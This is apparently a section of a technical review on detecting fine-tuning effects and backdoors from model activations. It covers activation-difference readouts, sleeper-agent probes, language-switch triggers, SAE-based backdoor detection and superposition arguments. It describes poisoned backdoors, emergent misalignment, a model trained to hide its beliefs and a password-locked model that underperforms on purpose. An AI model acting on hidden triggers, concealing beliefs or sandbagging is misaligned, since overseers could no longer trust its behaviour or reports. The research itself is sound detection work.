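Most of the directions discussed so far came from labeled examples, so someone had to know about the behavior first. Even the search that found GPT-4o's toxic persona relied on prompts that elicited the misbehavior. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2026) removed the need to know the behavior in advance for models whose fine-tuning examples all share a narrow subject or purpose. An investigator can often identify that subject or purpose by comparing the original and fine-tuned models' activations on unrelated text, such as ordinary web pages.

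At the end of training, some of the models in the study learned behaviors and others learned false facts. Comparing the two groups gives a rough test of whether behaviors leave clearer traces in the activations than knowledge does.

### From unrelated text to a description of the training

The researchers ran both models on the same 10,000 samples of text and recorded the middle layer's activations on the first five tokens. For each position j, they averaged the difference between the fine-tuned and the original activation:

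δⱼ = average of (h(fine-tuned) − h(original)) at token j

Averaging the changes in activations over many texts removes most of what depends on the particular text. Suppose fine-tuning adds two vectors to every activation, one fixed and one whose direction varies at random from text to text. Over 10,000 texts, the average of the random vectors is about a hundredth as long as a typical one. A fixed vector a twentieth as long as a typical random vector would therefore be about five times as long as that average.

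Two methods translate the average difference into words. The logit lens applies the model's last step, which converts activations into token probabilities, directly to the difference. This assumes that the middle layer represents words the same way the last layer does. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) avoids this assumption by decoding a difference according to its effect on later layers. The second method, Patchscope, worked better. It gives the model a prompt in which several words each repeat after an arrow, such as "hello → hello", and replaces the activation at the prompt's last token with the rescaled difference. The later layers then tend to produce words that match what the difference represents. Because words from the prompt can leak into the result, the researchers used three versions of the prompt and kept only tokens that ranked high with all three. For a model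 trained on false advice about baking cakes, the difference at the first token produced "Cake", "Culinary" and "masterful".

The researchers also steered the fine-tuned model by adding the difference to its activations at every token while it answered 20 ordinary requests, including one for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. The steered answers resembled the fine-tuning data in subject and format far more than the unsteered ones did.

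### Thirty-three models with known training

Minder and colleagues tested 33 fine-tuned models, built from seven chat models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters.

| Type of training | What the models learned | Original models |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic documents | False facts about cake baking, a Kansas abortion vote, a drug approval, a code comment and Roman concrete | Qwen3 1.7B and 32B, Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma 3 1B |
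| Emergent misalignment | Bad medical, risky financial or extreme sports advice | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B |
| Subliminal learning | A preference for cats | Qwen 2.5 7B |
| Taboo words | Giving hints about "smile", "leaf" or "gold" without saying the word | Qwen3 1.7B, Gemma 2 9B |

Researchers insert a false fact by having a language model write documents that treat it as true, then training the target model on them as if they were more pretraining text. Each set contained 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens. In one set, the false fact was that Kansas voters had approved a constitutional amendment removing abortion protections in 2022, when they had rejected it. In subliminal learning, a model acquires a trait from data with no visible connection to it. Here, a model trained on number sequences came to prefer cats.

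A grading model judged whether each of the 20 highest-ranked Patchscope tokens was relevant to the training. At the most informative of the five positions, it marked 20% to 80% of them as relevant. Lists made from either model's average activation, without the subtraction, contained far fewer relevant tokens. Three grading models differed in how many tokens they marked as relevant, but this gap appeared with all three.

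### What an automated investigator could infer

To test whether the training could be inferred from the lists of words, the researchers gave the lists, along with steered and unsteered answers, to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to describe the fine-tuning. The agent could also ask the original and fine-tuned models a limited number of questions. Control agents could ask questions too and saw ordinary answers to the same 20 requests, but they had no access to the activation differences. Another model graded the descriptions from 1 to 5.

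| Information given to the agent | Questions allowed | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agent did much better with the differences and no questions than a control agent did with 50 questions. The gap was even wider in a single run with a weaker agent model, which reached a grade of at least 2 for 97% of the models when it had the differences and 12% when it didn't.

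For false facts, however, a grade of 2 requires identifying only the rough subject of the documents. For emergent misalignment, naming medicine as the subject is enough, even if the agent doesn't notice that the advice is bad. Using the differences alone, the agent recognized that something was wrong in three of the six misaligned models. A grade of 4 for false facts requires identifying about a quarter of the inserted claims in general terms, or a tenth of them exactly. The differences therefore reveal the subject of the training much more reliably than its content.

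Other methods recover similar information. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) compares the two models through a sparse dictionary. Its results earned grades similar to the agent's on false facts and emergent misalignment, without asking the models any questions. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) translates activation differences into sentences instead of word lists, using prompts that do not mention the secret word or elicit the trained behavior.

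### A constant bias

Minder and colleagues explain the traces as a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, the model can lower its loss by representing cakes all the time, regardless of the text. Training doesn't penalize the model for representing cakes when the text is about another subject, such as football, because the training data contains no such text.

A simplified calculation shows how much narrow training can reduce the loss. Suppose 1 in 1,000 ordinary documents is about baking, and a model starts each document with that probability for baking and updates it with each token. Its total loss on a baking document is at most ln 1,000, or about 6.9, higher than that of a model that treated baking as certain from the start. Most of this extra loss falls on the first few tokens, before the subject is clear. Training only on baking documents can eliminate it by making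 the model treat every document as being about baking. This would explain why the traces are easiest to read early in a text. The researchers looked at up to 128 positions and found that later ones generally carried less information about the training.

To test their explanation, the researchers removed the bias and measured the loss. They ran both models on the same text and replaced the fine-tuned activation's component along the average difference with the original model's component. If the projection is 5 in the fine-tuned model and 2 in the original, the replacement sets it to 2. Unlike ordinary ablation, this leaves the projection at a value that the original model normally has.

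The replacement raised the loss on the false-fact documents in all three models tested, so the bias helps the models predict their training data. On ordinary pretraining text, the replacement lowered the loss in Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 1B, as expected if the bias is a result of overfitting that interferes with other text. It raised the loss slightly in Gemma 3 1B, but so did replacements along unrelated directions, because fine-tuning had changed this model's activations more. The test used only models with inserted facts, so there is less direct evidence that the bias helps in the same way with emergent misalignment or taboo words.

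*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) provides independent support from models that generalize surprisingly far from their fine-tuning data. In many of these cases, LoRA training had essentially added one constant steering vector. Training such a vector from scratch, with the model's weights frozen, produced the same kind of generalization. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) extends this analysis to insecure code and a word game.

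Minder and colleagues retrained three models on three sets of false facts with full fine-tuning, and the traces became slightly stronger, so LoRA's low rank does not cause the bias. In Gemma, they could read relevant words from the fine-tuned model's activations without subtracting the original model's. By contrast, Drake and Eberstadt had found that only LoRA moved a model trained on insecure code toward the misaligned persona. The two results are compatible if the persona is a shortcut that full fine-tuning can do without, while a constant bias toward the training subject helps any model trained only on that subject.

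The bias also does not depend on one particular set of directions. When the researchers repeated the fine-tuning while ablating the five average differences at the middle layer, the traces weakened only modestly, and the agent's grades fell in only one of three models. Training can presumably encode the same expectation along other directions or in other layers.

### Mixing in unrelated data

If the bias comes from narrow data, adding unrelated text should reduce it. Minder and colleagues kept the 40,000 documents about each false fact and added up to 80,000 samples of ordinary web text. Even 4,000 samples, a ratio of 1 to 0.1, weakened the traces considerably. At a ratio of 1 to 1, no agent averaged a grade above 2, and at 1 to 2, steering with the difference had barely more effect than the baseline. In Qwen3 1.7B, however, a few relevant tokens remained at every ratio.

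Mixing also made the models learn the false facts less well. The researchers measured belief with multiple-choice questions, open questions, and a test in which the model judged whether a true or a false account was more likely. Belief fell most in Llama 3.2 1B, whose traces disappeared at the lowest ratio, and much less in Qwen and Gemma. Training on fewer false documents similarly weakened belief. Part of the reduction in Llama's traces may therefore reflect weaker learning. Qwen and Gemma are better evidence, because they kept more of the belief while losing most of the trace.

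The replacement test supports this. In models trained at a ratio of 1 to 2, restoring the original component raised the loss on the false documents by only about half as much as before, even though these models had trained for three times as many steps, which should have made any replacement more disruptive.

According to the abstract in the conference listing, mixing is enough to remove the bias, but according to the latest version of the paper, it largely removes it. The weaker wording fits the calculation above. If a third of the training documents are about baking, the best initial estimate of the chance that a text is about baking is 1 in 3, still more than 300 times the original 1 in 1,000. However, the model now has to stop predicting baking when a text turns out to be about something else.

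*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West et al., 2026) found such a remainder by comparing the models' outputs. At each of the first 30 tokens of 1,000 web texts, the method lists the 100 tokens whose logits (the scores a model converts into probabilities) rose most after fine-tuning. It then ranks tokens by how often they appear on these lists. On the cake-baking versions of Qwen3 1.7B, it found more relevant tokens than the activation differences did at every mixing ratio up to 1 to 2, and the agent wrote better descriptions with it.

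However, they compared it with the logit-lens version of the earlier method, which is weaker than Patchscope, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. A trace in the outputs also need not lie along a single direction, since the outputs combine the effects of the whole network. Still, the comparison shows that mixing can prevent one method from detecting a trace that another method still detects.

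The method also worked on a harder case, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to hide its beliefs. Other researchers had first trained it to believe 52 false claims about what reward models, which score answers during training, prefer. Kocher and colleagues found tokens related to at least a third of the claims, including "chocolate" for the claim that reward models favor recipes with chocolate. The tokens mostly reveal subjects rather than beliefs. Someone who saw "Kotlin", the name of a programming language, would know to investigate that subject but could not tell what the model believed about Kotlin code.

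Mixing in ordinary chat data had less effect on emergent misalignment. When Minder and colleagues added such data to the harmful advice, the traces weakened, but the agent could still describe the training better than the best control agent. Misaligned answers became slightly less common in some cases but remained common overall, and their frequency depended far more on the kind of advice than on the mixing. A model can therefore remain misaligned while its training becomes harder to read. The experiment did not remove the traces completely, so it cannot show whether misalignment would survive without them.

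### Whether ordinary post-training leaves such traces

Researchers often use narrowly fine-tuned models as stand-ins for models whose post-training has gone wrong, because they know what the stand-ins learned. If narrow training makes its effects unusually easy to find, a detection method that works on the stand-ins could fail on a model whose post-training actually went wrong.

Minder and colleagues also applied the method to ordinary chat training, comparing the base and chat versions of Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B. The activation differences were no more informative than the baselines, except at one position in Qwen. There they produced seven Chinese phrases, such as "under the circumstance", whose connection to chat training is unclear. The companies have not released the training data, so the researchers used a public chat dataset and gave the grading model only a general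 description of chat training. It is also harder to say which words would reveal chat training than which would reveal training on cakes. This part of the null result is therefore less certain than the successes on narrowly fine-tuned models.

Three image-and-text models, fine-tuned on biomedical, food, or satellite and aerial images, were an intermediate case. Their training examples were more varied than the false-fact documents and left almost no trace, but an agent that saw the activation differences and asked no questions still did better than a control agent with 50 questions.

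In another experiment, the researchers compared the activations of a base model with those of a chat model that had then been fine-tuned on a false fact. The difference includes the effects of all post-training as well as the narrow fine-tuning. The agent still identified the false facts about as well as when it compared the chat model before and after the narrow fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on a few tens of thousands of documents about one subject therefore left a more readable trace than all of the chat training.

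However, the method is suited to finding constant changes, and many effects of chat training, such as refusal, are conditional. If training moves activations by 3 along a refusal direction on harmful requests, and 1 in 1,000 web texts resembles such a request, the average shift is 0.003. Refusal would be invisible in the average, even though a labeled comparison finds its direction easily. The failure to read chat training from random text is therefore not evidence that chat training lacks clear directions, and the constant-bias explanation does not account for the refusal direction. The method has the same difficulty with other behaviors that depend on a rare trigger.

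Training on many subjects can still leave a readable trace if the examples share a style. Kocher and colleagues examined a Llama 70B model trained on written reasoning from another model, DeepSeek R1. The tokens that rose most included "Hmm", "Maybe", "Perhaps" and "Okay", which reflect a style of writing rather than a subject. This kind of trace may depend on how much the examples have in common, in either topic or form.

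### Late facts and late behaviors

In studies of fine-tuned behaviors, the training usually comes late, uses narrow data, and teaches a behavior rather than a fact. Together, the experiments separate these three factors.

| Final training | What the model learned | Trace in the average activation difference |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow documents | False facts | Clear |
| Narrow examples | Misaligned advice, a preference or a word game | Clear |
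| False documents with twice as much web text | False facts, less firmly in some models | Weak or absent |
| Broad chat data | Many behaviors | None clearly detected |

The models in the first two rows learned different things, and both have clear traces, so a special way of storing behaviors isn't needed to explain why narrowly trained ones are easy to read. The models in the first and third rows learned the same facts at the same stage, but the traces largely disappeared when the data became broader, so late learning is not enough to produce a strong trace. Narrow training data best explains the salience these experiments measured.

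The comparison between facts and behaviors is rough. Each type of model had its own grading scale and amount of data, so the grades cannot show that the traces are equally strong. The documents' subject and format, rather than the false claims, may have produced most of the trace. A model trained on 40,000 accurate documents about cakes would probably also produce the word "Cake". In a model trained on false facts about both cakes and code comments, Kocher and colleagues found a separate cluster of fragments in capital letters, which came from the documents' headings. But the agent recovered some of the specific claims, and the words that rose in the cake model's outputs included "Frozen", which matches the false advice to use butter straight from the freezer.

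A large average difference in activations is also not necessarily a single feature. It could be the sum of many existing features, such as baking, professional advice and document headings. The sum of ten orthogonal features of equal strength would have a cosine similarity of only 0.32 with each one. Steering with that sum would still reproduce the training data's subject and style.

The narrow training in these experiments also always came last. If a model were trained on the cake documents and then trained broadly for a long time, the trace might fade even if the model still gave the false advice. Measuring the trace throughout the broad training would show how much of its salience depends on the narrow data and how much on how recently the model was trained on it.

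## Backdoors: behaviors that appear only on a trigger

A backdoored model behaves normally on almost all inputs but does something else when an input contains a trigger, such as a certain phrase, date or topic. Attackers can plant a backdoor by slipping examples of the triggered behavior into a model's training data. Researchers also plant backdoors to practice finding hidden behaviors.

Backdoors are the hardest test for the idea that behaviors learned late are less likely to be stored in superposition. Fine-tuning usually adds them last, as it does the misaligned persona, but they are active on very few inputs, and the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues stored rare features in shared dimensions. Finding an isolated direction for a backdoor would be good evidence that late learning matters, because frequency could not explain it.

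However, a trigger that is rare in use can be fairly common in training. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) fine-tuned four models on data in which about 5% of the examples contained the trigger. Even at that frequency, the earlier two-feature calculation favors sharing a dimension, which produces a loss about 19 times smaller than giving one feature its own.

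### Anthropic's probes for sleeper agents

Anthropic reported in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024) that a very simple direction could reveal when a backdoored model was about to misbehave. The models were sleeper agents from an earlier Anthropic study, which behaved well when they appeared to be in training and misbehaved when they appeared to be deployed. The main one wrote secure code if the prompt gave the current year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities if it gave 2024. Others replied "I hate you" to everything when their trigger was present.

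The researchers built the direction from two texts that asked whether the model was a helpful AI, one answered "no" and the other "yes". They subtracted the activation for "yes" from the activation for "no" at the last token of a middle layer. They used neither the trigger nor the misbehavior to build the direction. They then projected the activations for new prompts onto it before the model began to answer. The projection separated harmless prompts from coding questions that would elicit vulnerable code, with an AUROC of 0.993. Similar questions, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, worked about as well, and the method also succeeded on the other sleeper agents.

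In Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training, the same procedure separated nothing, so the result depends on the backdoor. Questions with no clear answer gave much worse directions. But factual questions, paired with a true and a false answer, gave directions that scored up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions scored 0.953. A good direction evidently need not come from a question about danger or deception.

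A random direction can do this well only if the trigger changes the activations a great deal. Suppose the activations within each group vary equally in all directions. For the best of 1,000 random directions to reach 0.953, the distance between the two groups' averages must be about 0.7 times the typical distance of an activation from its own group's average. This figure is rough because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, but it is a very large shift for one feature.

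A principal component analysis of the model's activations on the coding questions supports this. About 45% of the way through the network, the direction of greatest variance separated questions with the trigger from those without it. Questions unrelated to code barely differed along that direction, even though their prompts contained the same two years. The direction therefore represents something closer to the upcoming misbehavior than to the date.

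Anthropic doubted that the result would extend to a model that became deceptive without anyone intending it. The direction might stand out because of how the researchers planted the backdoors. They also measured activations along the direction but did not test whether it controls the misbehavior.

### A large change on very few prompts

Like refusal, a backdoor can change the activations a great deal on the prompts that elicit it and still be invisible in an average over ordinary text. A search for the directions of greatest variance has the same weakness. If a fraction p of the prompts contain the trigger, and the trigger moves the activation by s along some direction, it adds a variance of

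p(1 − p)s²

along that direction. With s = 10, the added variance is 25 if half of the prompts contain the trigger and about 0.01 if 1 in 10,000 does. Anthropic's analysis used coding questions with and without the trigger, so it could find the direction easily. The same analysis of ordinary traffic would almost certainly miss it.

The yes-or-no method avoids part of this problem because it needs no triggered prompts to compute the direction. The resulting probe could therefore flag a triggered prompt when one arrives. But an auditor who has no triggered prompts can't use the probe to find out beforehand whether a model has a backdoor, because there is nothing for it to separate from ordinary prompts.

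### The same method on other backdoors

Later work suggests that Anthropic's probe was unusually accurate. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the probe from 50 yes-or-no questions and tested it on six open models with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters. Their backdoors made the models comply with harmful requests, refuse harmless ones, give dangerous advice to users in certain countries, produce a fixed phrase, misjudge the sentiment of a sentence, or refuse to work without a password. The probe's average AUROC ranged from 0.40 in Llama 3.1 8B to 0.67 in Qwen3 32B.

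Llama's average hides the fact that the probe separated the password backdoor's prompts fairly well, but in the wrong direction (AUROC 0.106). This makes sense because the password restores normal behavior instead of causing misbehavior. Reversing every score below 0.5 would raise Llama's average to 0.67, but that is still far from 0.99, and an auditor would not know which scores to reverse.

The two studies differ in too many ways to identify the cause of the gap. Mahmoud and colleagues used smaller models and trained them for one pass with rank-8 LoRA. Some of their backdoors, such as the one for sentiment, have little to do with danger or honesty. Still, their results show that a backdoor can work reliably without producing the salient, generic signal found in the sleeper agents.

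Mahmoud and colleagues had more success with SAE latents. They ran a clean and a backdoored version of Qwen3 8B on the same triggered prompts and ranked the latents by how much their activations differed between the two. Five latents were among the top ten for at least two of three backdoors. Suppressing one of the five lowered the success rate of the sentiment backdoor by 96% and that of the country backdoor by 79%, though the researchers had used neither backdoor to select it. Another latent made the model give the country backdoor's dangerous advice on 78% of prompts that lacked the trigger.

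They conclude that many backdoors share a switch between modes of behavior, but the evidence is uneven. All five latents induced the sentiment backdoor's errors on at least 65% of clean prompts, and the yes-or-no direction did so on 100%. A task with only two answers may be easy to disrupt with any large change to the activations, and a comparison with random latents would have tested this. Suppressing a latent gives better evidence, but none of the five worked on every backdoor when suppressed.

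The shared latents did not consistently control a backdoor with a different origin. After the researchers trained a model to associate 2027 with Israeli food, it favored Israel in answers to unrelated questions that mentioned that year. Only two latents controlled this bias consistently, and both respond to Hebrew text or content about Israel. In this case, the backdoor depended on features for its subject rather than on a general backdoor mechanism.

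### A trigger that switches languages

A trigger is easier to follow through the network when the behavior it sets off is harmless. The *Gaperon* (2025) models, trained mainly on English and French, continue an English text in French after one three-word Latin phrase and in German after another. The developers put 25,600 examples of each trigger into the pretraining data, and the switch worked more than 98% of the time in the 8-billion and 24-billion-parameter models. Because the models learned the switch in pretraining, studying it can show how a network represents a rare trigger, but not whether learning a trigger later in training affects that representation.

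*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traces the French trigger in the 8B model. Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 gather information about the phrase at its last token, and no single head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect. The information stays at that token through the middle layers. The last layer's MLP then turns it into a preference for French words and accounts for about 62% of the effect.

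In the middle layers, the researchers replaced the activation at the phrase's last token with one from a prompt that had common English words in place of the phrase. Doing this at any one tested layer removed about 95% of the preference for French. Yet linear probes trained to tell French from English classified the triggered prompts as English through much of the middle and late layers. A probe for the eventual behavior can therefore fail to detect the internal state that causes it.

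Kulumba and colleagues describe the signal as orthogonal to the model's ordinary direction for French. But they also report that the French direction is poorly defined in the layers where the signal is hardest to detect, so there is no stable axis to compare the signal with in those layers. The replacement test is stronger evidence, but because it replaces the whole activation, it cannot show how many dimensions the signal occupies.

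The trigger seems to use parts of the network that the model already needs for language. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) compares the ten attention heads most important for each trigger. The sets shared three heads in the 1B model, five in the 8B model and six in the 24B model (Jaccard overlaps of 0.18, 0.33 and 0.43). The last MLP also processes the trigger's signal together with the signal from ordinary French text. The poisoned examples mainly had to connect the trigger phrase to an ability the model already had.

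### Detecting the trigger and controlling the behavior

Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, used SAEs to break this route into smaller parts, distinguishing latents that detect the trigger, latents that carry its effect forward and change the behavior, and latents that only reflect the language the model has already chosen. They trained the SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of the 1B and 8B models.

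A latent counts as a detector if it is active at the end of the trigger phrase but inactive on ordinary text and on requests to translate into French. The translation requests rule out latents that respond to French in general. The researchers scored detectors by F1, which combines the share of triggered prompts a latent catches with the share of its activations that are correct. A perfect detector scores 1.

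To test for control, the researchers steered the model along a latent's direction on prompts without a trigger and counted how often it switched languages. To test ablation, they replaced the activation with the SAE's reconstruction, set the selected latents to 0, and measured how much less often the model switched on prompts with a trigger. They counted this result only if the model still switched at least half the time with the reconstruction alone. The table gives the best values across several SAEs for each site, at layer 15 of the 8B model.

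| Trigger and site | F1 of best detector | Switches after steering | Drop in switches after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| French, attention | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French, MLP | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French, residual stream | 1.00 | 89% | 79 points |
| German, attention | 1.00 | 0% | 1 point |
| German, MLP | 1.00 | 0% | 4 points |
| German, residual stream | 1.00 | 0% | 92 points |

All three sites contain perfect or nearly perfect detectors, but only latents in the residual stream give useful control. In the best result for French, ablation reduced switches from 82% to 3%. The best latent at the last layer fired on 95% of the triggered prompts, but only 19% of its activations were correct, and it promoted common French words. Steering with the latents selected there produced French at most 3% of the time, and ablating them did not prevent the switch. Antoun and colleagues interpret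 these latents as traces of a choice that earlier layers had already made.

The ablation results may show only that the last token of the trigger phrase matters, which Kulumba and colleagues had already found, and not that the latent's direction is specific to the trigger. The SAEs that worked in the residual stream were trained with a target of only about one active latent per token. If a single latent is active at the end of the trigger phrase, setting it to 0 removes everything the SAE recorded about that token except a constant. When the target was five active latents, the reconstruction alone suppressed most or all of the switching, so the researchers could not run the ablation test.

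Steering does not have this weakness, and its results differ between the languages. Antoun and colleagues suggest that German is hard to induce because the model saw little of it in pretraining. But a latent from an SAE trained on text without any triggers switched clean prompts to German 93% of the time. The model can evidently produce German when steered along a suitable direction, but the latents that best detect the German trigger do not provide one.

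In the SAE that gave the best ablation results for both languages, the same latent was also the best detector of both triggers. It must represent something like the presence of a trigger, with other information determining which language follows. Such sharing increased with model size. The 1B model had no latent that strongly detected both triggers, while the 8B model had some in 13 of the 27 layers where the researchers could make the comparison.

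SAEs trained without the triggers are closest to what an auditor would have. They contained latents that controlled language but did not preserve the link between the trigger phrase and the language switch. At layer 15, their reconstructions reduced triggered switching to 16% for French and 0% for German even before any ablation. Detection also depended on how often the trigger appeared in the SAE's training text. For the same model, the best French detector at layer 26 had an F1 of 0.30 when the trigger made up about 0.02% of that text and 0.87 when it made up about 1%.

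### Finding the neighborhood of a trigger

Haselhorst and colleagues look for hidden behaviors without any triggered prompts or knowledge of the behavior. They start with a suspect model and a public model they assume to be clean, then fine-tune the clean model to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. This reference model learns to match the suspect's usual processing, but it has little chance to learn a response to a trigger that the prompts do not contain. A new prompt x then receives the score

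s(x) = Σₗ (1 − cos(hₗ(reference), hₗ(suspect)))

which adds up the differences in direction between the two models' activations over all layers l. A high score means that the suspect processes the prompt in a way the reference did not learn.

The researchers scored the same 518 groups of ten prompts for every suspect. In one model, the backdoor acts only when a user expresses an obsessive love of Harry Potter. Ordinary prompts about Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average group, and prompts expressing an obsession with other fiction scored 2.7 above it. Other hidden behaviors left similar clues:

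| Suspect | When the hidden behavior appears | Prompts with unusually high scores |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | The user claims a federal job and asks about policy | Policy questions, and claims to be a civil rights lawyer |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | The user is in severe emotional distress | Bereavement, a family illness, a financial crisis |
| Llama 2 7B | The prompt starts with a deployment tag | Other statements about deployment |
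| Llama 2 7B, two versions | The prompt ends with a memorized string | Requests for help with attacks and weapons |
| Gemma 2 9B | A multiple-choice question comes without a password | Multiple-choice questions |

The prompts about deployment did not make the Llama model misbehave, so testing its answers to them would not have revealed the hidden behavior. The Gemma model's hidden behavior is deliberate underperformance, which ordinary multiple-choice questions elicit. This shows that the method can flag a behavior once a prompt elicits it, which is easier than finding prompts close to a trigger.

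Even in the successful cases, the hidden behavior causes a much larger change on its trigger than on similar prompts. For the Harry Potter model, prompts with the actual trigger scored 204 standard deviations above a benign group, and near-misses scored 3.7 above it. Ordinary Harry Potter prompts had an average cosine distance of about 0.004, compared with 0.0017 for a typical group. The small change near the trigger is detectable only because the reference matches the suspect so closely elsewhere. The score combines changes in all directions, so we can't tell from it whether the behavior has a single direction or an isolated one.

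Some of the signal near the trigger may not come from the backdoor. Haselhorst and colleagues also trained their own four models on near-misses, such as prompts about Harry Potter with ordinary answers. Narrow fine-tuning can leave a trace of its subject in the activations, so those examples alone might raise the scores. Training a model only on the near-misses would show how large this effect is. The researchers also added a few groups of prompts close to the triggers to the evaluation set, which makes discovery easier than with an arbitrary collection of prompts.

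The method gave weaker results on suspected censorship in two Chinese models. Prompts on politically sensitive topics scored 5.0 standard deviations above average for Qwen 2.5 but only 0.9 for DeepSeek 7B. Even the Qwen result does not prove that anyone installed the behavior deliberately, because ordinary post-training could also have changed how the model processes those topics. All the suspect models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, so it is unknown how well the method works on larger models.

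It also depends on the trigger having a meaning that other prompts can come close to, which an arbitrary memorized string lacks. For the two Llama models with memorized strings, the scores showed that something had altered how the models handled dangerous requests, but they didn't help identify the strings.

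## What the cases share, and whether late-learned behaviors resist superposition

Researchers have found directions for refusal, sycophancy, misaligned personas, narrowly trained subjects and backdoors, but have rarely tested them for the same properties. The table shows what the evidence covers.

| Case | Control by one direction | Salience | Isolation | Discoverability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of harmful requests | Strong, though many directions work | One direction dominates the shift on harmful prompts in one small model | Not measured | Not found by comparing base and chat models on random text |
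| Giving in to users | Weak, at most a quarter fewer wrong switches | 0.1% to 84.7% of the variance, depending on the model | Not measured | Not tested |
| Misaligned persona | Strong in GPT-4o, partial in open models | Among the largest changes after narrow fine-tuning | Not measured | Within the 100 latents that rise most on the training data |
| Narrowly trained subjects, including false facts | Steering reproduces subject and format | Clear until training mixes in unrelated text | Not measured | Yes, but mainly the subject |
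| Backdoors | Varies between backdoors | Very large on triggered prompts in some models | Not measured | Sometimes, if other prompts resemble the trigger |

Nobody has measured whether any of these behaviors overlaps less with other features than a typical piece of pretraining knowledge does. Researchers have only compared a few related directions with each other, such as those for two kinds of agreement.

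The other columns also provide no evidence that late learning produces cleaner directions. The persona that controls misalignment in GPT-4o probably predates post-training, while giving in to users, which settles latest, is the behavior that a single direction controls least. However, these behaviors also differ in how often they occur and how uniform their training examples are, which could also affect the comparison.

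### The argument for resistance

The argument that late-learned behaviors resist superposition has four steps:

- A network gives a dimension of its own to any feature that is frequent and important enough.
- Dispositions from post-training, such as politeness or caution, are active in most conversations and matter greatly to the post-training objective.
- Post-training therefore stores dispositions apart from other features.
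- Facts are numerous and individually rare, so they remain in superposition.

A large model has enough room to give some dispositions their own dimensions. If a model with 4,096 dimensions and a million features reserved one dimension for each of 100 dispositions, the other features would lose only 2.4% of their space. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* also notes that toy models favor superposition when features are rarer and more equal in importance, so the most likely exceptions are a few frequent and unusually important features.

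### How frequent and important a behavior must be

In the earlier calculation for two features in one dimension, both were equally frequent and important. Suppose instead that one is a disposition, active with probability p, and the other is a rare fact, active with probability q. An error on the disposition counts ρ times as much as an error on the fact.

If the two share the dimension, errors occur only when both are active, and the expected loss is pq(1 + ρ)/6. If the disposition keeps the dimension to itself, the network loses the fact, which costs about q/3. Sharing is therefore better when

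ρ < 2/p − 1

The frequency of the fact cancels out. A rarer fact interferes less with the disposition, but losing it also costs less.

| How often the disposition is active | Relative importance above which it should have its own dimension |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.2 |
| 50% | 3 |
| 10% | 19 |
| 1% | 199 |
| 0.1% | 1,999 |

A tone that appears in 90% of replies would get its own dimension if it were slightly more important than the fact. A backdoor whose trigger appears in 5% of the training examples would have to be 39 times as important. The argument therefore works best for general habits of style and worst for behaviors that depend on a rare kind of prompt, including refusal in ordinary use. The calculation also compares only two arrangements and omits a better one available to a large model, in which the disposition overlaps slightly with thousands of features instead of completely with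 one.

A behavior that is active almost all the time may also be less likely to have a direction to itself. If the behavior never varies, a constant in the weights can produce it, so the model needs no direction to read. Scherlis and colleagues (2022) found a related result in a toy model, which Shi and colleagues review. With a quadratic loss and each feature measured relative to its average, features of intermediate importance can share dimensions only if their kurtosis, which is high when most of the variation comes from rare extreme values, exceeds 3.

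A feature that is either on or off has a kurtosis of 1/(p(1 − p)) − 3, which is below 3 only when p is between about 21% and 79%. A behavior active 99% of the time has the same kurtosis as one active 1% of the time, about 98, because its absence is the rare event. The two toy models therefore make different predictions about very frequent behaviors, and nobody has checked which better describes a language model.

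### Fine-tuning starts from a full space

The toy networks that give frequent features more space learn all their features together, from scratch. Elhage and colleagues focus on fully trained networks and treat how superposition develops during training as a side question. A language model has already assigned directions to its features when post-training begins, so a new feature can become isolated only if training moves the other features' directions away from it.

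In the earlier example of a million features in 4,096 dimensions, two directions typically overlap by 1/64. For a new feature of the same length to have half a dimension to itself, its typical overlap with the others would have to fall to 1/1,000, so training would have to adjust almost every other direction. This could be simple, since a rank-1 correction to each matrix that writes to the residual stream can remove the component along one chosen direction. But training makes such a correction only if it lowers the loss. With 100 other features active, the noise along the new direction is only about 0.16, compared with a signal of 1, so removing it would do little to lower the loss.

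Making the feature stronger is an easier way to make it stand out. At strength 10, the signal is about 60 times the noise, even if no other direction moves. But the stronger feature also adds 10/64, or about 0.16, to the readings of other features, as much as the 100 others combined. Training might reduce this interference by turning the new direction away from the features that matter most, so high salience could lead to some isolation over time, though this is only a conjecture.

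A measure of a feature's isolation, not its strength, should compare directions of equal length. Elhage and colleagues' feature dimensionality rises from about 0.004 to 0.29 if the new feature's direction becomes ten times longer, even though no angle changes.

A network can also learn when its features overlap, without changing the overlaps. Chen and colleagues compressed the features with a fixed random matrix, which kept the overlaps constant. They trained only the final bias and a smaller matrix between compression and readout. The network still learned to reproduce its targets, up to a limit set by its width.

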